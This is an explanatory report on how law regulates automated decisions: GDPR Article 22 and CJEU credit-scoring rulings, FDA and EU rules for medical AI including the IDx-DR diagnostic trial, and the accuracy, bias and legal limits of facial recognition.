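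The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke. It pointed out that some rights in the same chapter apply without being invoked, such as the right to be told how an organisation will use one's data. Recital 71 says that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise not allowed. The Working Party also argued that treating Article 22 as a right to object would make the contract and consent exceptions pointless. Objecting would mean asking for a human to step in, which people can already demand under those exceptions.

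Another of its arguments for the prohibition reading is that nobody can both consent to an automated decision and object to it. This argument is weaker, because consent could be how a person waives the right to object. But the prohibition reading has a large practical advantage, since people who don't know that software rejected them can't object. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, its ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The ruling describes Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

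### Any machine, if the decision matters

None of the tests depends on how the machine works, so the rules on automated decisions covered even simple programs that were far from being agents. The online system of Svea Ekonomi, a lender, compared applicants' ages with a limit and rejected those above it. In April 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the company to correct its practices, because age alone doesn't show whether someone can pay, and to tell applicants more about the logic of its decisions.

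Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a warehouse robot that sorts boxes and learns to stay indoors, however sophisticated its learning algorithm. The robot is an agent, but sorting boxes has no significant effect on anyone's rights or circumstances. The same is true of a chess program that beats every human player.

Of the four questions for telling agents from other systems, only whether a person makes the decision matters for Article 22. The "effects" in the article are what happens to the person subject to the decision, whether or not the program took those effects into account. Software that experiments with borrowers' interest rates could fall under Article 22 because it affected their finances, not because it is an agent. A scorecard with an automatic cut-off would qualify for the same reason.

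The safeguards also apply to the individual decision. If an applicant successfully contests a refusal, the bank reverses it, but the software keeps applying the same cut-off to the next person. Under the GDPR, regulators can go further and order the organisation that runs the system to stop processing the data altogether.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the SCHUFA case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR took effect. SCHUFA sells banks and other businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet payments. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave similarly.

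A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator took no action against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

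The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the term broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. All sides accepted that the scoring was profiling. As for the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

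The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic of the score. The bank would have to explain it if its own decision was automated, but generally couldn't, because it didn't know the logic. An applicant could then ask both companies and never learn why the score was low. This is a good reason to put the duty to explain on the company that has the formula.

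However, the ruling makes a credit score's legal status depend on how the lender uses it. A score below 600 is a decision if the bank buying it refuses everyone who scores that low, but the same score is probably not a decision if the bank interviews those applicants and lends to 40% of them. A credit bureau therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell which rules apply to it.

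The Working Party's test is whether the clerk has real influence over the decision, while the CJEU's is how strongly the bank relies on the score. A competent clerk with full authority might still agree with the score 97 times out of 100. The bank's decision would then involve a human, but the score itself could count as an automated decision, although the CJEU didn't set a percentage at which this happens.

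When a score counts as a decision, SCHUFA needs an exception to the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court identified only one possible exception, a section of Germany's data protection act that sets conditions for using credit scores. The court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with the GDPR, partly because the section covers the use of a score but not its creation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether the section was a valid legal basis, without which SCHUFA would have been breaking the prohibition.

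### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation, but Article 22 doesn't, and recitals only guide interpretation. The binding duty to inform people is in Articles 13 to 15, under which they can get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Working Party took this to mean general information, such as the factors behind a credit score and their overall weight, not an account of one particular decision.

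The CJEU went further in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must therefore describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result.

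In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the CJEU reasoned that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because it isn't an intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented applicant in the American scorecard example, that could mean pointing to their card balances.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't simply refuse to explain a decision. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR.

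This division of labour is sensible for a scorecard, but it will be harder to follow for machine-learning models, where the reasons for a refusal can depend on the attribution method.

### The Digital Omnibus and the UK's replacement

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would restate the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also relax the contract exception, so that automating a decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from the member states' side of the negotiations, reproduces the Commission's reasoning, under which a company would still have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

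The Commission's argument has some merit, because a human could make almost any loan decision, so the exception would almost never apply under a very strict test. But the change would let a lender with 40 applications a day automate all its refusals, as well as one with 20,000. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that companies could justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups.

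The member states seemed to share some of these doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's February text. That text was an early draft, since the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists five compromise texts between January and June. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could start once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text and adopt it, the 2016 wording of Article 22 stays in force, along with the CJEU's interpretation of it.

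The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles generally allow, rather than prohibit, significant decisions made by computer alone, if the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Such decisions remain prohibited, with narrow exceptions, when they rely on sensitive data such as health records.

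The Act also adopts the Working Party's idea by defining a decision as solely automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Under the Act, a British bank that automatically refuses online loan applications no longer has to show that a contract makes this necessary, or obtain explicit consent, unless it uses sensitive data. It must still provide a person who can change the decision.

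## Medical software that diagnoses or advises

American medical device law can exempt a program that advises doctors, as long as the doctor can check the basis for its advice. Programs that analyze scans, photographs or electrocardiograms don't qualify. IDx-DR, for example, diagnoses an eye disease from photographs in primary care clinics, without a specialist looking at them.

### When software is a medical device

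In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. A program that analyses retinal images is therefore a device if it is meant to find signs of disease, but not if it is meant to unlock a door.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market. The main routes, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes, are:

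| Device | Usual route | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, low risk | Usually no review before sale | Compliance with general rules, such as registration and reporting of harm |
| Class II, moderate risk | 510(k) notification | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on sale |
| Low or moderate risk, but nothing comparable on sale | De Novo request | Safety and effectiveness, judged without a comparison device |
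| Class III, high risk | Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence |

A De Novo decision also creates a category to which later products can be compared. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 85 later 510(k) clearances in the same category.

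Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation specifically classifies software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

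Makers can generally certify class I software themselves, but they need an independent assessment for class IIa and above, which matters a lot to a small company. Rule 11 has no exception for advice that a doctor can check, so it applies to some programs that American law does not cover.

### What the Cures Act took out

Congress narrowed the American definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016. The Act removed software for hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain medical data. It also removed some software that advises clinicians. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, such software has to meet specific criteria, of which there are four:

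1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software.

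The first criterion excludes most software that people think of as medical AI. The FDA guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A program that recommends follow-up based on the single result can therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that interprets the stream can't. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also remains a device.

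The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the FDA can apply it before anyone has used the product. It is therefore easier to enforce than the European test of whether a clerk has real influence over a decision, but it gives less assurance about what happens in practice. The software does not become a device if a doctor approves every recommendation without reading the explanation.

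In its guidance, the FDA takes some account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when there is little time to think. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, its maker would need to comply.

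In 2022 the FDA considered software a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. The 2026 guidance drops that language, and the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this area perhaps the most significant change in the guidance, but also "a bit confusing". The 2026 position is more practical, since adding bad options to a list wouldn't help a doctor. However, it relies more on the doctor's ability to review the software's reasoning, because the doctor has no alternatives to compare.

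### IDx-DR, from photograph to referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if nobody treats it in time. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR was designed to let an ordinary clinic do the screening. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. It works as follows:

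1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. An image-quality algorithm checks the field of view, focus, colour balance and exposure. If the pictures aren't good enough, the operator takes them again, and after three failed attempts uses drops to widen the pupils.
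3. Separate detectors search the photographs for typical damage, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on a total of more than a million image patches.
4. A classifier combines the detectors' results into a disease level and compares it with a fixed threshold.
5. The program reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy, which for this purpose includes swelling at the centre of the retina. If it did, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it didn't, the patient should come back for another screening in 12 months.

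The analysis takes seconds. The product, now called LumineticsCore, sends the result straight to the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. "Autonomous" here means that no doctor reviews the images at the clinic. A specialist still examines the patients the software refers and decides on any treatment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, assumes contractual liability, and calls this exceptional.

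The developers used separate detectors for these signs of damage instead of a single large network that goes directly from photographs to a diagnosis. They argue that the signs are the same in people of every ethnic group, which should reduce the risk of bias, and that overlapping detectors are harder to fool with small changes to an image. This is plausible, but evidence on accuracy has to come from patients.

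### The 2018 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the system after four hours of training.

For comparison, certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, as well as cross-sectional scans. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's results. The researchers could compare the two for 819 participants:

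| Result from IDx-DR | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found no or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom a test detects) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without it whom a test clears). These differ slightly from the raw proportions in the table because they come from a statistical model. Midway through the trial, the researchers started recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases, and they corrected the specificity for this.

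Both estimates exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The formal statistical test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, and the result passed comfortably. The specificity result is stronger because its whole interval lies above the target.

Among the 500 participants recruited without the high-blood-sugar criterion, 97 (19.4%) had more than mild disease. In 1,000 similar patients, IDx-DR would detect 169 of the 194 cases and miss 25. It would also refer 75 people who didn't have more than mild disease, so about 7 in 10 referrals would be correct. A mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary specialist visit, whereas a missed case could delay treatment by a year. The cases missed in the trial were mostly the less severe ones, and the program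 detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies looked at different patients, so they don't provide a head-to-head comparison, but they suggest that the expert readers set a standard many specialists wouldn't meet in an ordinary examination.

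The trial also shows how narrow the diagnosis is. Of 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, IDx-DR flagged only 5. It wasn't designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient with a negative result could easily believe their eyes are healthy.

IDx, the company that made the system, funded the trial. To protect the results, a contractor locked the program before the trial began and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

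### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Even a complex algorithm such as a neural network is locked if its maker freezes it before sale. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It might clear a photograph in January, then flag the same photograph in June after learning from new cases. The trial's sensitivity figure would then apply only to the January version.

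In April 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* acknowledged that traditional device regulation wasn't designed for adaptive AI software. It said that the AI software the agency had cleared or approved by then typically contained only locked algorithms, which don't change with use. Under the existing rules, a maker that retrained its model would often have needed another review before releasing the new version. Such reviews protect patients from harmful updates, but they also delay improvements.

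The discussion paper proposed that makers could get changes approved in advance. With the original application, a maker would submit a list of the changes it expected to make, together with a protocol for making them safely. The protocol would cover how to collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update. Changes within the plan would need only documentation, not another review. The FDA illustrated the idea with hypothetical products:

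| Product | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms with the same sensitivity | Within the plan |
| Intensive care alarm | Warning 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable | New review possible |
| Skin lesion app for dermatologists | Support for two more phones | Within the plan |
| Skin lesion app for dermatologists | A version for patients | New review possible |
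| X-ray check for misplaced feeding tubes | Alerts to nurses as well as radiologists, in high-confidence cases | Within the plan |
| X-ray check for misplaced feeding tubes | Detection of pneumonia | New review possible |

The alerts to nurses would be acceptable because the maker had listed that change from the start and set a performance level the software had to reach first. The earlier warning in intensive care could be very useful, but predicting a crisis is a different task from detecting one, and the plan's tests didn't cover it.

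In each of the approved examples, the maker tests the new version before releasing it. The skin lesion app "learns" from patient data, but it does so in a separate version from the one on dermatologists' phones. Patients therefore encounter a series of locked algorithms. The FDA also envisaged that updating and testing could be fully automated, which would be closer to learning in use.

### Change control plans since 2019

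The proposal was only a discussion paper, and the FDA noted that carrying it out might require new powers. Congress granted them in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. A maker can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application and make changes that follow the plan without a new submission, as long as the device stays safe and effective.

According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the FDA's draft guidance covered both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make by hand. The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

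It is hard to tell whether the FDA has authorised a continuously learning device since 2019. Its public list of AI-enabled devices gives the date, submission number, product name, company, review panel and product code, but not whether the algorithm is locked. Alshahrani found only two entries whose names mention a change control plan. Even a complete list of plans wouldn't show which devices learn continuously, since a company can use a plan just to release a new locked version every few months.

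### How many devices there are, and what they do

By the end of 2019 the FDA had authorised 232 of the AI-enabled devices now on its list. The list now has 1,614 authorisations and covers decisions up to 29 June 2026. A new version of a product can get its own entry, and Alshahrani estimates that the list represents 1,195 distinct devices. About 96% of the authorisations went through the 510(k) route. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA apparently hadn't authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026.

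Few of these products had to pass a trial like IDx-DR's. Alshahrani cites research that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. In other work Alshahrani cites, most evaluations used existing data instead of following new patients. A 510(k) applicant mainly has to show that its product is equivalent to an older one, which may not have contained any AI.

In a 2025 study for *npj Digital Medicine*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and his team found that 1,016 authorisations of AI medical devices covered 736 distinct devices. Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* reports that 84.1% of these devices help to assess patients, for example through diagnosis or monitoring, while the other 15.9% support interventions such as surgery or radiotherapy. In a separate classification, 85.6% of the devices use AI to analyse data,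 and the rest use it to help generate data, for instance by improving an image.

Only three of the devices worked from electronic health records. This is probably partly because the Cures Act can exclude software that advises doctors based on records from the definition of a device, but not software that reads images.

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, classified 57.5% of 1,357 FDA listings as interpretation of images and signals, 28.0% as decision support and prediction, and 7.7% as treatment planning and support. The last figure is about half of Lotter's share for interventions, but the two studies use different categories, and Rowe and colleagues count listings instead of distinct devices.

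Neither figure measures how many devices act on patients by themselves. A radiotherapy planning program belongs in the treatment category even if a specialist checks every plan, so the share of devices that deliver treatment without a person's approval must be smaller. Triage programs count as assessment software, but they can move a scan up a radiologist's queue before anyone has looked at it, which affects how long other patients wait.

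### The four questions for IDx-DR

IDx-DR makes a diagnosis without a person deciding, so it is more autonomous than a credit score that a loan officer reads. But it only makes the diagnosis. The clinic makes the referral, and a specialist decides on treatment.

The program would produce the same result from the same photographs even if every specialist practice in a region closed and patients had nowhere to be referred, because it doesn't choose a diagnosis for its effects. It doesn't estimate whether a patient will keep their sight or select a result to bring about any later change in the patient. Its developers did care whether patients kept their sight, and they considered the consequences of missed cases and needless referrals when they set the threshold.

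The image-quality check follows a fixed procedure with a limited number of attempts, though it looks a little more like goal-directed behaviour because the program rejects a photograph and gets a better one. The program would still recommend the eye drops even if they started making photographs worse.

IDx-DR was locked during its trial, so it didn't learn from its results. An adaptive version could learn without becoming an agent. If it retrained every night on specialists' diagnoses of the patients it had referred, it would get better or worse at matching those diagnoses, but it still wouldn't choose its results according to what they would lead to. Its training data would also include few of its misses, because patients with a clear result don't see a specialist. Lenders have the same problem, because they can't observe whether applicants they refuse would have repaid. A program that learned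 which treatments led to better health would be more like an agent, and pumps that dose insulin automatically come closer to that.

IDx-DR can't represent or influence its own correction, either. Its inputs are photographs of eyes, which contain no information about whether the company plans an update or a clinic wants to stop using it. A clinic can stop at any time, but it would then have to go back to referring patients for examinations that fewer than half of them attend on schedule.

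## Facial recognition

Facial recognition software estimates whether two images show the same person. By the end of 2019, Illinois required companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces, several American cities had barred their own departments from using the technology, and a British court had ruled on police cameras that scan crowds.

### From a photograph to a match

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, describe how these systems work. They wrote the study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The usual steps are:

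1. A detector finds the face in the image.
2. A neural network turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers also known as a template.
3. The software compares two vectors and produces a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the software reports a match.

Real vectors often contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a camera image gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two stored photographs give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common method multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The first photograph scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.7 only the first matches.

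Each facial recognition developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, and some scales run from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. A score of 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that two images show the same person. Interpreting it requires testing how often images of different people score at least that high.

A face recognition network learns from photographs labelled by identity, but it has no built-in category for any particular person, so it can compare people who weren't in its training data. Gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female, work differently. Grother and colleagues point out that people often cited two studies of gender classifiers as evidence that face recognition was inaccurate, although neither study had tested face recognition.

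The same comparison has several uses:

| Use | What the software compares | Output | Possible result of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone (one-to-one verification) | One face with the owner's template | Match or no match | A stranger gets in |
| Watchlist camera (one-to-many search) | Each passer-by with everyone on the list | An alert if a score reaches the threshold | Police stop the wrong person |
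| Criminal investigation (one-to-many search) | One photograph with a large database | A fixed number of the most similar people, such as 50 | An innocent person becomes a suspect |

An investigative search typically has no threshold, so it returns 50 candidates even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. In that case, an investigator has to rule out all 50.

### Scanning a crowd

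Suppose 10,000 people walk past a police camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 80% of the people on the list and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 | 9,985 | 9,995 |

Only 4 of the 14 alerts are correct, even though the software clears 99.9% of the people who aren't wanted. Those people so outnumber the wanted ones that even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

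The false alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist. If two different people match with probability f and the list has N people on it, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is close to N × f when the result is small. The 0.1% in the example could come from a list of 500 people and an f of two in a million. With 5,000 people on the list and the same threshold, the camera would produce about 100 false alerts instead of 10. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, notes that some algorithms don't follow this formula, and that their false alert rate stays roughly constant as the database grows.

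The police can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. For instance, a higher threshold might cut the false alert rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, resulting in one false alert and three true ones.

Recent police figures are much better than those in the example. More than 470,000 people walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, London. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the force counted one false alert and more than 170 arrests. A false alert rate of 0.1% would have produced about 470 false alerts. But these figures don't include wanted people the cameras missed.

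Arrest rates also vary widely between forces. Police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is about one arrest per 15,600 faces, compared with roughly one per 2,800 people in Croydon.

### Errors by race, sex and age

The 2019 NIST study tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates of failure to match two photographs of the same person differed much less, usually by a factor below 3.

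In high-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False match rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly. But several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matter, though the study didn't investigate causes.

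Much smaller gaps than these can affect who gets stopped. If 8,000 of the 10,000 passers-by belong to a group with a false alert rate of 0.05%, and 2,000 to a group with a rate of 0.3%, there are still 10 false alerts in total, but 6 of them involve the smaller group. A test that reported only the average rate would not show this difference.

Some developers had largely avoided the problem by 2019. Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives for some of the one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. They didn't test images from video surveillance, so their figures don't directly measure how well facial recognition works with street cameras.

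The gaps remain in many newer algorithms. NIST's leaderboard guide, last updated in December 2025, describes a one-to-many system with a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another such system, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. The test database contained over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

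NIST advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This is good advice for a watchlist camera, where a false match can lead to a police stop, although it means missing more wanted people from every group.

### Consent to the template in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates the second step, in which software turns a face into a template. Before a company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get their written consent. It can't sell the data and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

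The Act applies to private companies, but not to state or local government or to contractors working for them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Whether a company complies does not depend on how accurate its system is.

Two court rulings in 2019 made such lawsuits much easier. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a theme park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue over a violation of the Act without showing any further harm. In *Patel v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court let users sue over software that suggested whom to tag in photos. It held that creating a face template without consent could harm a person's privacy enough to support a case in federal court.

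Facebook later paid $650 million to settle. In 2021 it shut down the feature and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Enzuzo, a privacy software company, notes that the Act excludes photographs, but that the biggest cases have concerned face maps made from them.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out with a face scan on 250 days could then claim for 500 violations, or $500,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation. The legislature amended the Act in 2024 to count repeated collection from the same person by the same method as one violation. At the same rate, the worker could now claim at most $1,000 for collection, but an employer with thousands of staff would still have a good reason to ask for consent.

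In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after errors harmed customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. False positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

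### Bans on government use

San Francisco's ordinance of May 2019 took the opposite approach to the Illinois Act. It barred city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition but didn't restrict private companies. The wording also covered face unlock on city employees' iPhones, so the city had to amend it that December. One-to-one verification on a phone raises few of the concerns that led to the ban, so a rule about one-to-many searches would have fit better.

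California's AB 1215, which the governor signed in October 2019, banned state and local police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. The ban took effect in January 2020 and expired three years later because legislators did not renew it.

Some later American rules set conditions instead. In 2022 Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a law that requires algorithms to have found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The second condition matters because an algorithm can find nearly every true match and still produce many false ones. Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result.

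The Detroit settlement followed a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition errors as of March 2026. One was the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

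### Police cameras after Bridges

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). The system could compare 50 faces a second with a list of fewer than 800 people (UK Police Law Blog, *Let's face it*). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the system had scanned him at least twice, including at a protest against the arms trade. He lost his case in the High Court in September 2019, so at the end of that year the British ruling on the subject allowed the police to continue.

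The Court of Appeal partly reversed that ruling in August 2020. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, explains that the force's use of facial recognition was not "in accordance with law", which the right to private life requires. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done a proper data protection impact assessment or met its duty to consider equality. It had not checked whether the software was biased, though the judges did not find that it was.

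But the court did not demand a new statute. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) notes that better police policies could be enough. The High Court applied that approach in April 2026, when it rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised policy. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, had spent 30 minutes trying to convince officers that he wasn't a wanted man after the system matched him to his brother.

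The British government now plans to put the rules in a statute, using the Police Reform Bill to require evidence of independent bias testing and create a regulator that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. It also wants to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. In Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, campaigners call for a judge or other independent authority to approve each deployment.

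Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and the country must have its own law allowing it. British police could scan a crowd for someone wanted on a shoplifting warrant if their policy allowed it, but the EU exceptions wouldn't cover that.

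### A match and an officer

When a watchlist camera produces an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person, but a door that opens automatically for a matching face involves no human check. The officer's check is hard because the software has already selected people who look alike. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect. Officers had compared the images themselves but still held him for nearly ten hours.

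In either case, the software doesn't select its outputs for their effects. It would give two photographs the same similarity score whether the police ignored every alert or arrested everyone it flagged. The system's owner sets the threshold, as a lender sets its cut-off.

The typical facial recognition system doesn't learn in use. Grother and colleagues tested fixed algorithms and noted that customers' systems normally don't adapt to local data either. Adding a suspect to the watchlist gives the software another face to compare against, but doesn't change how it compares faces. Some phones do update the owner's template as their face ages. This is a limited form of learning, based on the owner's appearance rather than the consequences of unlocking the phone.

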